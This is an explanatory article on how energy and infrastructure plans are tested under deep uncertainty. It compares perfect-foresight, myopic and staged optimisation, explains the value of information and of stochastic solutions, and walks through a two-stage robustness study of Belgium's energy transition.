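# Testing Policies with Perfect and Limited Foresight under Deep Uncertainty, and How Early Decisions Close Off Later Options

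## What is a perfect-foresight test, and what is a staged one?

A perfect-foresight test of a long-term plan assumes that the planner knows every future event before making the first decision. In a staged test, the planner commits to some decisions first and learns of later events only as they happen. Analysts use these calculations for plans that run over decades, such as national energy strategies, water supply and flood defences, because nobody can try out such a plan in reality and start again if it fails. The two tests can give different results. A power company that knew today that gas prices would triple in fifteen years would build differently from one that found out only when it happened. By then, the better choice might cost too much or take too long.

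### Deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes with usable probabilities, and economists often call this risk. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn next year, but its records give a good estimate of how many, so it can set its prices accordingly. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, calls uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or decision-makers disagree about, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable different developments are, or how to value the outcomes. RAND, the American research organisation, gives almost the same definition on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*.

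The Channel Tunnel between England and France is an example of not knowing how the system works. Most of the passenger forecasts left out low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the trains still carried fewer people than predicted. Better probabilities for the variables in those forecasts would not have helped much, since most of the forecasts did not include the airlines at all.

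Walker grades uncertainty in four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, people admit they might be wrong but do not measure by how much. At level 2, statistics describe the uncertainty adequately, as they do for an insurer. At level 3, analysts can list several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, and at level 4 they know only that they do not know. Walker reserves the term "deep uncertainty" for level 4. That standard is hard for a computer test to meet, because someone must first write each scenario down in numbers. A very large and varied set of scenarios may include some surprises that no expert would have picked out, but it cannot include a kind of event that nobody thought of.

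### What a planning model computes

Most of these tests use an optimising planning model, a program that searches for the cheapest set of investments that meets a list of requirements. The user supplies expected demand, technology costs, fuel prices and limits such as an emissions cap. The National Renewable Energy Lab's *Regional Energy Deployment System (ReEDS) Model Documentation* describes a typical example, which estimates what kinds of power plant and transmission line the United States will need, and where. Some models find the best mix of plants for a single future year. GenX, another power-planning model, can either do this or plan over several stages, in which case it also determines when to build. Foresight about investment matters only in runs with several stages.

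An invented example shows why. A country needs the output of one new power plant in the 2030s and again in the 2040s. A gas plant costs 4 billion to build and a wind farm costs 10 billion. Both last twenty years, and the country pays for them in equal parts over that time, so gas costs 2 billion a decade and wind 5 billion. Wind needs no fuel. Fuel for the gas plant costs 2 billion in the 2030s, then triples to 6 billion in the 2040s. The country has to go on paying for a gas plant even if it stops using it. Leaving out discounting, the costs in billions are:

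| Plan | 2030s | 2040s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in both decades | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Gas, then wind | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Wind in both decades | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A planner who knows about the price rise builds the wind farm at once and pays 10. A planner who looks only at the 2030s builds the gas plant, because it costs 4 for that decade and the wind farm costs 5. In the 2040s, keeping the gas plant would cost 8 and switching to wind costs 7, so the same planner switches and pays 11 in total, even though each decision was the cheapest available for its decade.

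### Three assumptions about foresight

Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, a review of energy planning studies, distinguish three assumptions. Under *perfect foresight*, the model solves one problem for the whole period:

$$\min \sum_{m} DF_m \,(CAPEX_m + OPEX_m), \qquad DF_m = \frac{1}{(1+d)^{m-m_0}}$$

Here $m$ runs over the years in the model, often five years apart, and $m_0$ is the first of them. The planner spends $CAPEX_m$ on building the system and $OPEX_m$ on running it. The discount factor $DF_m$ reduces later costs at a yearly rate $d$. A bill of 1,000 euros due in 2050, discounted to 2010, counts as 671 euros at a rate of 1%, 142 at 5% and 22 at 10%. Because the sum covers every period at once, what happens in the last period can change the first investment.

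A model can run many scenarios and still assume perfect foresight within each one. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) does this for a large set of possible futures for Switzerland between 2025 and 2050. The range of results shows how much the best plan depends on the future, but not how well a planner would do if they had to start building without knowing which future was coming.

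Under *limited foresight*, the planner sees a window that runs from period $t_1$ to period $t_2$. Keppo and Strubegger (2009), in *Implications of Limited Foresight and Sequential Decision Making*, write the problem for one window as

$$\min \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} \frac{C_t\,x_t}{(1+r)^t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_t x_t \le b_t,\; x_t \ge 0$$

where $x_t$ stands for the decisions in period $t$, $C_t$ for their costs and $r$ for the discount rate. $A_t$ and $b_t$ hold the limits, such as the amount of oil left in the ground. If the window stretches from the first period to the last, this is perfect foresight again. If it is shorter, the model has to solve a chain of such problems, one for each position of the window.

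*Myopic foresight* is the extreme case, in which each window holds a single period:

$$\min \; CAPEX_m + OPEX_m \quad \text{for each } m \text{ in turn}$$

The discount factor drops out because there is no later period to weigh against the present one. According to MacroEnergy's *Multi-stage modeling overview*, a manual for planning software, a myopic run solves one problem per stage and carries forward the plants built and retired so far. It also counts building costs as yearly payments, much as the example above charged 5 billion a decade for the wind farm. Otherwise, a planner looking only one decade ahead would weigh the full price of a twenty-year asset against ten years of use.

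Ruiz Manuel and colleagues point out that many myopic models limit foresight about what to build but keep perfect foresight about operating decisions, such as when to fill and empty storage. Modellers can limit operational foresight too. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026), a study of Europe's 2022 energy crisis, compares a planner who knows the whole year's demand, weather and fuel prices with one who sees two weeks at a time. For early commitments, the foresight that matters is about what to build.

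### A 30-year window that moves by 10 years

Solving a chain of windows in this way is called a rolling horizon. Keppo and Strubegger, then both at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, built it into MESSAGE, a model of the world's energy system, for the years 2000 to 2100. The planner always looks 30 years ahead and decides again every 10 years:

| Step | Planner sees | Becomes final | Still open to revision |
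|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000–2030 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2030 |
| 2 | 2010–2040 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2040 |
| 3 | 2020–2050 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2050 |

In the first step, the model finds the cheapest plan for 2000 to 2030. The planner carries out the first ten years, and no later step can undo those investments. The other twenty years are provisional. The window then moves to 2010–2040, and the model solves again with information about one more decade and a different starting point. Existing plants, the remaining fossil fuel and limits on how fast an industry can grow carry over through changes to $A_t$ and $b_t$. Early decisions therefore narrow the later ones, even though the planner can revise the provisional years.

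A plan can change considerably between steps. When the window opened in 2050, the cheapest plan had the world using 244 exajoules of oil in 2070. Two steps later, when the planner had to make the final decision for 2070, that figure had fallen to 162.

The method lets the modeller vary the length of the windows and choose whether they overlap, but the start of the window must move forward at every step, which makes some decisions final. Keppo and Strubegger also describe a version with two separate 50-year blocks, in which all decisions for the first half of the century are irreversible by 2050. In any version, the result is optimal for each window alone but may not be optimal for the whole century.

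### What staged revelation adds

A short window limits how far ahead the planner sees, but in an ordinary rolling-horizon run, everything it sees inside the window is correct. With Keppo and Strubegger's windows, the planner would see a 2055 price shock in 2030, when the window first reaches that far, and would have 25 years to prepare. Few real shocks give that much notice. Under staged revelation, the information inside the window can be wrong, so the planner would keep seeing normal prices for 2055 until the shock arrived.

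The same thing happens in the gas and wind example if the planner looks at both decades, the longest possible window, but doesn't know the price will rise. Fuel appears to cost 2 billion in each decade, so gas appears to cost 8 billion over both decades, against 10 billion for wind, and the planner builds the gas plant. The price then triples, the planner switches to wind, and the total is 11 billion, the same as the short-sighted planner paid. If the government had set a ceiling of 10 billion, the goal would have been feasible under perfect foresight but infeasible in the staged test, even with the same scenario and technologies.

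With a window of one period, the distinction mostly disappears, because the planner sees nothing of later periods. *Identifying dealbreakers and robust policies for the energy transition amid unexpected events* (Coppitters, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a study of Belgium. The planner's investments for 2030 are final before the model starts revealing shocks, in five-year steps. Keppo and Strubegger's program could do something similar, because it accepts new information at any step. They suggest trying a sudden cut in Russian gas supplies to Western Europe, but in their published comparison both planners face the same scenario and only the length of the window differs.

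In a staged test, unlike a perfect-foresight test, the modeller has to decide what the planner believes before the news arrives. In the Belgian baseline, the planner assumes that nothing unexpected will happen. This assumption is simple and needs no probabilities, which suits deep uncertainty, but it probably makes the planner more naive than a real ministry that has lived through an energy crisis. Stochastic models instead give the planner a list of possible futures with a probability for each, so that it can hedge from the start, but reliable probabilities are hard to find.

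Researchers use "myopic" and "limited foresight" loosely. Keppo and Strubegger call their 30-year version the "Myopic MESSAGE model", and Coppitters and colleagues switch between "myopic" and "limited" for the same runs. *Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment* (Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini, 2024) applies "myopic" to a planner who sees four years ahead, roughly one electoral cycle. *Myopic versus perfect foresight target setting for Indonesia’s net zero electricity transition* (Yuwono, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) applies it to emission targets set in advance by the modeller rather than calculated by the model. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, uses "sequential limited foresight" for a period-by-period run that takes some information from a run over the whole horizon. Readers therefore have to check the length of the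 window, and what the planner knows inside it, in each study.

### How rare staged tests are

Ruiz Manuel and colleagues searched the Scopus database in January 2025 for peer-reviewed studies that optimise an energy system over time, at the scale of a country or larger. They sorted the 308 studies that used a single model by their foresight assumption:

| Foresight | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
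| Perfect | 219 | 71% |
| Myopic | 35 | 11% |
| Limited | 5 | 2% |
| Direct comparison of approaches | 3 | 1% |
| Unclear | 46 | 15% |

Excluding the unclear cases, 84% of the reviewed studies use perfect foresight. Coppitters and colleagues write that "nearly all" energy models use it, which is a little strong, especially as myopic studies have become more common since 2020. But staged tests must be rarer than the table suggests, because a study counts as myopic if its window is one period long, even if nothing unexpected happens in it. Coppitters and colleagues know of only a handful of myopic studies that examine unexpected events. The review also leaves out government reports, so the share in official planning could be different.

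Limits on computing power explain much of the pattern. Solving all periods together takes far more computation than solving them one by one, so modellers who want perfect foresight give up detail. Among the 181 studies that reported enough to compare, the median perfect-foresight model treated its whole territory as one region and represented operations with 16 time steps. The median for myopic and limited-foresight models was nine regions and 2,920 time steps, or one every three hours for a year. Two published results that differ in foresight will therefore usually differ in resolution too, and the gap between them cannot be attributed to foresight alone. Keppo and Strubegger, in one of the three direct comparisons, avoid this problem by running the same model on the same scenario twice.

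## What can each kind of test prove?

When a model runs the same scenario with and without perfect foresight, the run with foresight can never do worse. A perfect-foresight test can therefore prove that a goal is unreachable, even though no real planner has that much information. It cannot prove that anyone would reach the goal in practice.

### Why foresight never hurts

A decision rule is *nonanticipative* if every choice depends only on what the planner knows when making it. "Build a wind farm in 2030 if gas was expensive in 2029" is nonanticipative, but "Build a wind farm in 2030 if gas will be expensive in 2040" is not, because nobody in 2030 can know the 2040 gas price. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, also call nonanticipative rules "temporally feasible".

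In any one scenario, a nonanticipative rule produces an ordinary list of decisions: what to build in 2030, in 2035 and so on. A planner who knows the scenario can pick any list the model allows, including that one. Write $c(a,\omega)$ for the cost of decisions $a$ in scenario $\omega$, $A(\omega)$ for the decisions that meet all the limits there, and $\alpha(\omega)$ for the decisions that follow from rule $\alpha$. Then

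$$\min_{a \in A(\omega)} c(a,\omega) \;\le\; c(\alpha(\omega),\omega) \quad \text{for every scenario } \omega$$

If the left-hand side is above the cost ceiling, so is the right-hand side, whatever the rule. If $A(\omega)$ is empty because nothing meets the emissions budget, no rule can meet it either. Before starting the staged test in their Belgian study, Coppitters and colleagues therefore drop every scenario that was infeasible under perfect foresight, since it would be "inevitably infeasible" there too.

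Success under perfect foresight proves much less. Suppose a country can afford one new harbour, on its north coast or its south coast, and a storm will later destroy every harbour on one of the two. A planner who knows where the storm will hit builds on the other coast, so the goal passes the perfect-foresight test in both scenarios. A planner who doesn't know has no safe plan, because each choice fails in one of the scenarios.

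A success in a staged test proves more than a failure does. It shows that a particular early decision, followed by a particular way of making the later ones, works in that scenario without advance knowledge. A failure does not rule out that a different early decision or a more cautious planner would have succeeded.

| Result | Perfect foresight | Staged test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal missed | No plan meets it in this scenario | These early decisions, with this way of making the later ones, miss it |
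| Goal met | Some plan meets it if the planner knows the scenario | These decisions meet it without advance knowledge |

All four conclusions apply only within the model. The Belgian model fixes energy demand in advance and caps imports, so a scenario it cannot solve might still be manageable if people used less energy. But the model also assumes a central planner who builds quickly as soon as a technology becomes cheap enough, which Coppitters and colleagues acknowledge may be faster than a real country could build.

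The two runs must also have the same limits and add up costs over the same years. If a staged run costs less than the perfect-foresight run of the same scenario, either the analyst has made a mistake or something besides foresight differs between them. Even a correct perfect-foresight plan is the best one only for the period up to the model's final year. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues describe how models take fewer future years into account as that year approaches. They start to select more plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, because most of the fuel bills would come after the final year and are left out of the total.

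### Three planners

A comparison between perfect and myopic foresight involves two planners. The *informed planner* knows the future, while the *short-sighted planner* either ignores it or relies on a single forecast. Interpreting the result requires a third, the *hedging planner*, who does not know the future but considers every possible one and makes the best choice available.

In an invented example, a town has to build a power plant before it knows whether demand for electricity will be low or high, which are equally likely. A small plant costs 4, plus 10 for a later top-up if demand is high. A large plant costs 8 in either case. A planner who wants a single forecast might well use the average of the two demand levels, even though that middling demand will never occur. With middling demand, the small plant's top-up would cost only 3.

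| Planner | Builds | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Small if low, large if high | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Hedging | Large | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Short-sighted | Small | 4 | 14 | 9 |

The short-sighted planner expects medium demand, for which the small plant would cost 7 in total and the large one 8, and so builds the small plant. A planner who looked only at construction costs would compare 4 with 8 and make the same choice.

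The gap of 2 between the informed and hedging planners is due to missing information. Better planning cannot reduce it, because the hedging planner already makes the best use of what they know. The gap of 1 between the hedging and short-sighted planners is due to short-sightedness, and better planning would remove it without any new information. A perfect-versus-myopic comparison gives only the total of 3, so attributing that total to bad planning would overstate the effect of bad planning threefold.

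These quantities have standard names in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that works with probabilities. Let $x$ be the early decision, $\xi$ the scenario, and $z(x,\xi)$ the total cost if the planner responds as well as possible once the scenario is known. $E$ stands for the average over scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and $\bar{x}$ is the best early decision for the average scenario. The costs of the three planners are then

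$$WS = E\big[\min_x z(x,\xi)\big], \qquad HN = \min_x E\big[z(x,\xi)\big], \qquad EEV = E\big[z(\bar{x},\xi)\big]$$

$WS$ is the *wait-and-see* cost, because the planner waits to see the scenario before deciding. $HN$ is the *here-and-now* cost. $EEV$ is the average cost of a plan made for the average scenario. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is $HN - WS$, which is 2 in the example. The *value of the stochastic solution* (VSS) is $EEV - HN$, which is 1. The term VSS comes from *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (Birge, 1982).

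Neither value can be negative. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) gives a neat reason for EVPI. The here-and-now problem is the wait-and-see problem with one extra constraint, that the early decision must be the same in every scenario:

$$x(\omega_1) = x(\omega_2) = \dots = x(\omega_N)$$

Adding a constraint can never reduce the minimum cost, so $WS \le HN$. The hedging planner can choose $\bar{x}$ or something better, so $HN \le EEV$. Madansky had worked out relations between these problems by 1960, in *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*.

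EVPI is zero only if the hedging planner's decision is the best one in every scenario, as *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) shows in a study of cargo ships. VSS is zero if the plan made for the average scenario is already the best hedge. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) points out that EVPI is also the most anyone should spend on finding out about the future. The town should not pay 3 for a demand forecast, even a perfect one.

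VSS measures one kind of short-sightedness, trusting the average forecast. A planner in a rolling-horizon run may be short-sighted in other ways, and may remain so in every later period. The analyst can still subtract the hedging planner's cost from that planner's cost, but the result is not the textbook VSS.

### How the total divides in real studies

The shares of the loss due to ignorance and to short-sightedness vary widely. *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022) gives all three planners' costs when future shipping demand is uncertain. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (Higle and Wallace, 2003) gives the three planners' profits in a textbook-style problem about a furniture maker that must decide how many desks, tables and chairs to make before it knows how many it can sell. The short-sighted planner's profit of $865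 is calculated from the paper's prices and probabilities.

| Case | Informed | Hedging | Short-sighted | Price of ignorance | Price of short-sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port, yearly cost | $1,221m | $1,225m | $1,246m | $4m | $21m |
| Furniture, profit | $4,165 | $1,142 | $865 | $3,023 | $277 |

Short-sightedness accounts for 84% of the total gap at the port and 8% at the furniture company. A reader who saw only the total could not tell that the port needs better planning while the furniture company needs better information.

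The port example also shows that foresight can be worth little even when uncertainty is large. The informed planner's yearly cost ranges from $286 million to $2,336 million across the ten scenarios, yet knowing the scenario in advance saves only $4 million on average. Presumably, similar early investments make sense in most scenarios. The furniture example is different because the right number of tables to make changes with demand. Each unsold table loses money, and making too few means losing sales.

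The value of foresight can also depend on the budget. In *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026), a study of protecting healthcare facilities from floods, perfect information would cut the expected cost by $121 million with a budget of $50 million, but by only $22 million with a budget of $300 million. This is probably because a planner with a small budget can protect only a few sites and gains a lot from knowing which will flood, while one with a large budget can protect most of them anyway. Separately, planning for the average flood depth led to serious underinvestment, which can be fixed without perfect information.

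Many comparisons leave out a planner who knows the forecasts may be wrong and hedges against that. *Defining Resilient Energy Pathways* (Baiocco, Colombo and Rocco, 2025) reconstructs investment in Italian power plants from 2000 onwards and compares a planner who knew actual electricity demand with one who relied on the official forecasts of the time. Those forecasts were too high, so the second planner built too many gas plants and paid slightly more overall. The comparison cannot show how much of the extra cost hedging would have avoided.

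Hard limits can also make the VSS infinite. If the town could not buy a top-up at any price, the small plant would fail outright when demand was high, so its average cost and the VSS would both be infinite. *Predictive and prescriptive analytics for multi-site modelling* (2023), a study of services for frail and elderly patients, warns that this often happens to plans made for the average case. Modellers can replace the hard limit with a financial penalty, but then they can make the plan look as bad as they like by raising the penalty. For goals such as a fixed emissions budget, identifying the scenarios in which a plan fails is therefore more informative than averaging its costs.

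### Why separate solutions undervalue flexibility

Analysts with many scenarios often solve each one separately under perfect foresight, then average the plans or look for what they have in common. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, identifies this as a wait-and-see calculation, because each plan is made by a planner who already knows the scenario. Such a planner has no reason to pay for flexibility.

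Suppose the town has another option, a small plant with room to expand. It costs 5 to build, and expanding it if demand is high costs another 4. The total is 5 if demand is low (compared with 4 for the ordinary small plant) and 9 if demand is high (compared with 8 for the large plant). The expandable plant isn't the best choice in either scenario, but it costs 7 on average, less than the large plant's 8, so the hedging planner should build it. No number of separate perfect-foresight runs would reveal this, because the expandable plant would not appear in any of their solutions.

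Higle and Wallace's furniture maker has the same problem. A chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10, so a company that knows its demand never makes chairs, whether demand is low, medium or high. Averaging the three plans also gives no chairs. But if the company has to buy wood and labour before it knows the demand, and can decide afterwards what to make, the best plan is to buy enough for 80 desks and 110 tables and use some of it to make 200 chairs if demand turns out to be low. Selling the chairs recovers much of the money already spent. The expected profit is $1,730, compared with $1,142 when the company has to fix its production in advance.

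Schmidt finds something similar in a model of a fully renewable European energy system that stores energy as hydrogen. Two planners choose what to build without knowing the weather. One then runs the system knowing the whole year's weather, while the other sees one month at a time and weighs the possibilities beyond it. Only the planner with limited foresight stockpiles hydrogen in case of a bad winter. That planner also installs up to 25% more solar capacity, because sunshine is more predictable than wind. Both planners hedge when they build, so the difference comes from ignorance about the weather rather than short-sightedness.

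*Assessing flexibility, risk, and resilience in low-carbon power system planning* (Püschel-Løvengreen, Mhanna and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of planning the Australian grid, using 34 possible transmission lines and 18 scenarios over 20 years. The first method solves each scenario separately and chooses among the solutions by their *regret*, the gap between a plan's cost in a scenario and the lowest possible cost there. The second takes all the scenarios into account in a single calculation and can adjust the investments as events unfold. The second method's plan had an expected cost of about $23 billion. The first method's plan cost $1.5 billion more on average, and its worst scenario was $4 billion more expensive.

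The higher average cost is partly built in, because the single calculation minimizes average cost over those same scenarios and probabilities. The worst case is better evidence. Grid operators choose plans by their worst regret to be cautious, but here that method led to a riskier plan.

### Charging the planner for foresight

The wait-and-see cost is a lower bound on any real planner's cost, but it is often too low to be much use. *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) describes a way to tighten the bound. It combines an *information relaxation*, which lets the planner see some or all of the future before deciding, with a penalty for using that extra knowledge. The penalty is designed not to disadvantage a planner who decides without the knowledge.

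In the original two-plant example, suppose the town's planner must pay a charge of 5 for building the small plant when demand will be low, and gets a refund of 5 for building it when demand will be high. A planner who doesn't know the demand is equally likely to pay the charge or get the refund, so the small plant's average cost is still 9. The informed planner, who built the small plant only when demand would be low, would now always pay the charge for it. The small plant would cost 4 + 5 = 9 with low demand and 14 − 5 = 9 with high demand. The large plant costs 8 in both cases, so the informed planner always builds that. Foresight no longer lowers the average cost, and the bound rises from 6 to 8, the same as the hedging planner's cost.

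For a charge $\pi(a,\omega)$ that averages zero under every nonanticipative rule, the general result is

$$E\Big[\min_{a \in A(\omega)} \{c(a,\omega) + \pi(a,\omega)\}\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\alpha \text{ nonanticipative}} E\big[c(\alpha(\omega),\omega)\big]$$

The bound holds because the informed planner can always copy the hedging planner's decisions and pay no charge on average. It remains valid even if the charge is not exactly right. With a charge and refund of 2, the informed planner pays 6 or 8, and the bound is 7. This is looser than 8 but better than the bound with no charge.

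A suitable charge lets a perfect-foresight calculation prove more. Suppose the town wants to keep its average cost at or below 7. The ordinary wait-and-see cost is 6, which doesn't rule this out. The charge of 5 raises the lower bound from 6 to 8, which proves that no plan can meet the goal without advance knowledge.

Brown and colleagues prove that a charge always exists that closes the gap completely. Unfortunately, calculating it requires the value of the best possible plan, which is what the analyst wanted to find out in the first place. Analysts use approximations instead, and Brown and Smith show how well these can work for a shop that orders stock over five periods. The shop pays for goods left over and for orders it cannot fill on time. They consider fairly steady demand and much more erratic demand with the same average:

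| Expected cost | Steady demand | Erratic demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan without foresight | 294 | 607 |
| Perfect-foresight bound, no charge | 248 | 248 |
| Perfect-foresight bound with a simple charge | 293 | 600 |

A shop that knows its future demand orders exactly what it will sell, so erratic demand costs it nothing extra. The real cost more than doubles when demand is erratic, but the bound without a charge for foresight stays the same. The simple charge cancels only the benefit of knowing the current period's demand, but this is enough to bring the bound within about 1% of the real cost.

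Revealing only part of the future can also show which information matters most. In another version of the problem, ordering costs and average demand change over time. With erratic demand, the best plan without foresight costs 644. If the shop knows all future ordering costs and average demand levels, but learns actual demand only as it occurs, the bound is 637. If it also knows actual demand in advance, the bound drops to 300. Almost all of the advantage therefore comes from knowing individual demand figures rather than the trends.

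### What survives without probabilities

EVPI, VSS and the charges for foresight are all averages, so they need a probability for each scenario. Under deep uncertainty, planners may be unable to agree on these probabilities. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* raises this objection to stochastic methods in energy planning, as do Baiocco and colleagues.

The inequality at the start of this section needs no probabilities, because it compares two costs within one scenario. If a goal is infeasible under perfect foresight, it is infeasible for every planner in that scenario, however likely the scenario is. Measuring the extra cost of a fixed decision in each scenario also needs no probabilities, and neither do some comparisons between decisions. With a cost ceiling of 8, the town's large plant succeeds in both scenarios and the small plant in only one, so the large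 plant is the safer choice whatever the probabilities. If the town also cares about cost below the ceiling, the small plant has the advantage of saving 4 when demand is low, and the town needs some way to weigh the two scenarios.

Even then, it may not need exact probabilities. If the chance of high demand is $p$, the small plant costs $4 + 10p$ on average and the large plant costs 8, so the large plant is better whenever $p$ is above 40%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 50% or 90% can still agree to build the large plant. The informed planner pays $4 + 4p$ on average. The price of ignorance is the difference between that and the average cost of the better plant, and it peaks at 2.4 when $p$ is 40%. A forecast is therefore never worth more than 2.4 to a town that wants the lowest average cost, whatever the true probability.

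*Long-Run Electric Power System Planning Enhancements* (Spyrou, 2019) applied stochastic programming and robust decision making to Bangladesh's power system. Stochastic programming was more practical, but robust decision making, which tests plans across many scenarios to find where they fail, gave decision-makers more information.

Coppitters and colleagues avoid probabilities by counting the scenarios in which an early decision still succeeds. A decision that succeeds in 60% of the scenarios does not necessarily have a 60% chance of success, because the percentage depends on which scenarios the analysts generated. They could lower it by adding more scenarios with a severe import crisis, even though a real crisis would be no more likely.

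## How is a two-stage robustness test carried out?

In stage one of their Belgian study, published in April 2026, Coppitters and colleagues test whether a planner with perfect foresight can meet a climate goal at a tolerable cost in each of 1,000 scenarios. In stage two, they run the staged test on only the scenarios that passed, and count how many the planner can still manage after committing to a set of investments for 2030.

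Belgium is a difficult case. *EnergyScope Pathway*, by Limpens, Rixhon and colleagues, puts the country's own renewable energy at about a third of its forecast demand, and in 2020 Belgium got 89% of its energy from non-renewable sources. The study uses their model, which chooses among 112 technologies to supply the country's electricity, heat, transport and industrial raw materials at the lowest cost, in five-year steps from 2020 to 2050. To limit distortions near the final year, the model subtracts the value that equipment still has in 2050 from the total cost. It subtracts 75% of the price of a solar panel installed in 2045 with a 20-year life, for example, but nothing for equipment that the planner scraps early.

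### Drawing up the scenarios

The researchers collected possible shocks from earlier studies of energy disruptions and turned them into 46 parameters. Ten kinds of shock can strike separately in 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, which makes 40 parameters. The other six take a single value for the whole scenario. In a February 2025 preprint of the study, Coppitters and colleagues describe how bad each shock can get:

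| Shock | Parameters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of imported electrofuels, biofuels or electricity | 12 | No imports in that period |
| Resistance to solar panels, onshore wind or offshore wind | 12 | No new capacity in that period |
| Resistance to replacing heating systems or vehicles | 8 | No replacements in that period |
| Weaker exchange rate | 4 | Imported technology costs 40% more |
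| Higher energy demand | 4 | 15% more demand in each period |
| Delay to small nuclear reactors, geothermal power, ammonia-fired power plants or ammonia cracking | 4 | The technology never arrives |
| No carbon capture | 1 | The technology never arrives |
| Closure of existing nuclear plants | 1 | All close by 2035 |

Electrofuels are fuels such as hydrogen, ammonia and synthetic methane that other countries make from electricity. Without shocks, Belgium can import up to 275 terawatt-hours (TWh) of them a year by 2050. Each of the 40 repeating shocks has six possible strengths, from 0% to 100% of the worst case. In one scenario, Belgium might lose 60% of its electrofuel imports in 2035, none in 2040, all of them in 2045 and 40% in 2050.

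The parameters allow around 10³⁵ combinations, far too many to run. A random sample would leave some regions crowded and others empty, so the researchers used a Sobol sequence, a list of points that a fixed formula spreads evenly. With one parameter, the sequence begins 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875, and new points keep landing in the gaps between earlier ones. With 46 parameters, each point is a list of 46 numbers between 0 and 1, and each list becomes one scenario. For a shock with six strengths, the preprint converts the Sobol number $s$ into a strength using

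$$\tilde{s} = \min\left(\frac{\lfloor 6s \rfloor}{5},\, 1\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A value of 0.7 becomes 4/5, or 80% of the worst case. The formula divides the range into six equal parts, so each strength comes up about equally often.

This makes the average scenario very harsh, which is reasonable because the scenarios are a stress test, not a forecast. In a typical period, Belgium loses half of its imported electrofuels, biofuels and electricity, and demand ends up 30% higher than expected. Only about one scenario in five keeps existing nuclear plants open throughout.

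Even 1,000 well-spaced points are sparse in 46 dimensions. If each parameter could only be high or low, there would still be 70 trillion combinations. The sample covers single shocks and pairs of shocks well, but it misses most combinations of many shocks. In the preprint, the success rates and average costs had settled to within 5% by the 1,000th scenario. This is evidence that the averages are reliable, but the sample may still miss some dangerous combinations.

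### When does a scenario count as a failure?

A scenario fails stage one if the planner cannot keep within a carbon budget, or can do so only at an excessive cost.

The budget limits Belgium's energy-related emissions to 1.5 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2050. Coppitters and colleagues started from a global budget of 420 billion tonnes, which gives a 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. They gave Belgium the same share of this as its share of global energy emissions in 2020:

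$$420 \times \frac{0.124}{34.8} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion tonnes}$$

At its 2020 rate, Belgium would use up the budget in about 12 years.

There is no obvious point at which a transition becomes too expensive, so the researchers derived the cost limit from the results. They ranked the scenarios that met the carbon budget from cheapest to most expensive and plotted the cost against the share of scenarios covered. Costs are percentages of what the transition would cost with perfect foresight and no shocks. The curve is fairly flat for most scenarios and then turns sharply upwards. The limit is the point where its slope exceeds 5, so that covering another 1% of the scenarios raises the cost by more than five percentage points.

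Suppose covering 80% of the scenarios means accepting costs of up to 125%. If covering 81% raises that limit to 129%, the slope is 4 and the added scenarios count as successes. If covering 82% then raises it to 135%, the slope is 6, and the scenarios added in this step and all the more expensive ones count as failures. The researchers ignore the first 10% of the curve, which is also steep.

The limit therefore depends on which scenarios are in the sample and on the chosen slope, which was 1 in the preprint. Coppitters and colleagues accept that any threshold is subjective, but say theirs produces cost tolerances in line with the 10–30% that modellers commonly allow when they look for alternatives to the cheapest plan.

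### Finding the dealbreakers

After stage one, the researchers have 1,000 scenarios, each with a list of shocks and a label of feasible or infeasible. They use scenario discovery to look for simple rules that connect the shocks to the labels. The Belgian study uses a classification tree, which sorts the scenarios through a series of yes-or-no conditions. An algorithm tests every cut-off for every parameter and picks the condition that best separates feasible from infeasible scenarios. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups.

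To compare conditions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The tree in the preprint uses the Gini index:

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of failures in the group. The index is 0 if all the scenarios have the same label and 0.5 if half of them fail. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 scenarios fail, and 450 of the failures are among the 500 scenarios without carbon capture. Splitting the scenarios by whether carbon capture is available then reduces the average index from 0.5 to 0.18.

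A tree with enough branches could sort the whole sample perfectly, but many of its rules would reflect chance patterns in that sample. Coppitters and colleagues therefore limited the number of branches and checked the tree on scenarios they had not used to build it. In the preprint, a tree with a single condition sorted 80% of these scenarios correctly, and a tree with eleven final groups sorted 84%. They also gave the algorithm running totals for demand growth and for resistance to each kind of renewable power, because a country may recover from one bad period but not from four.

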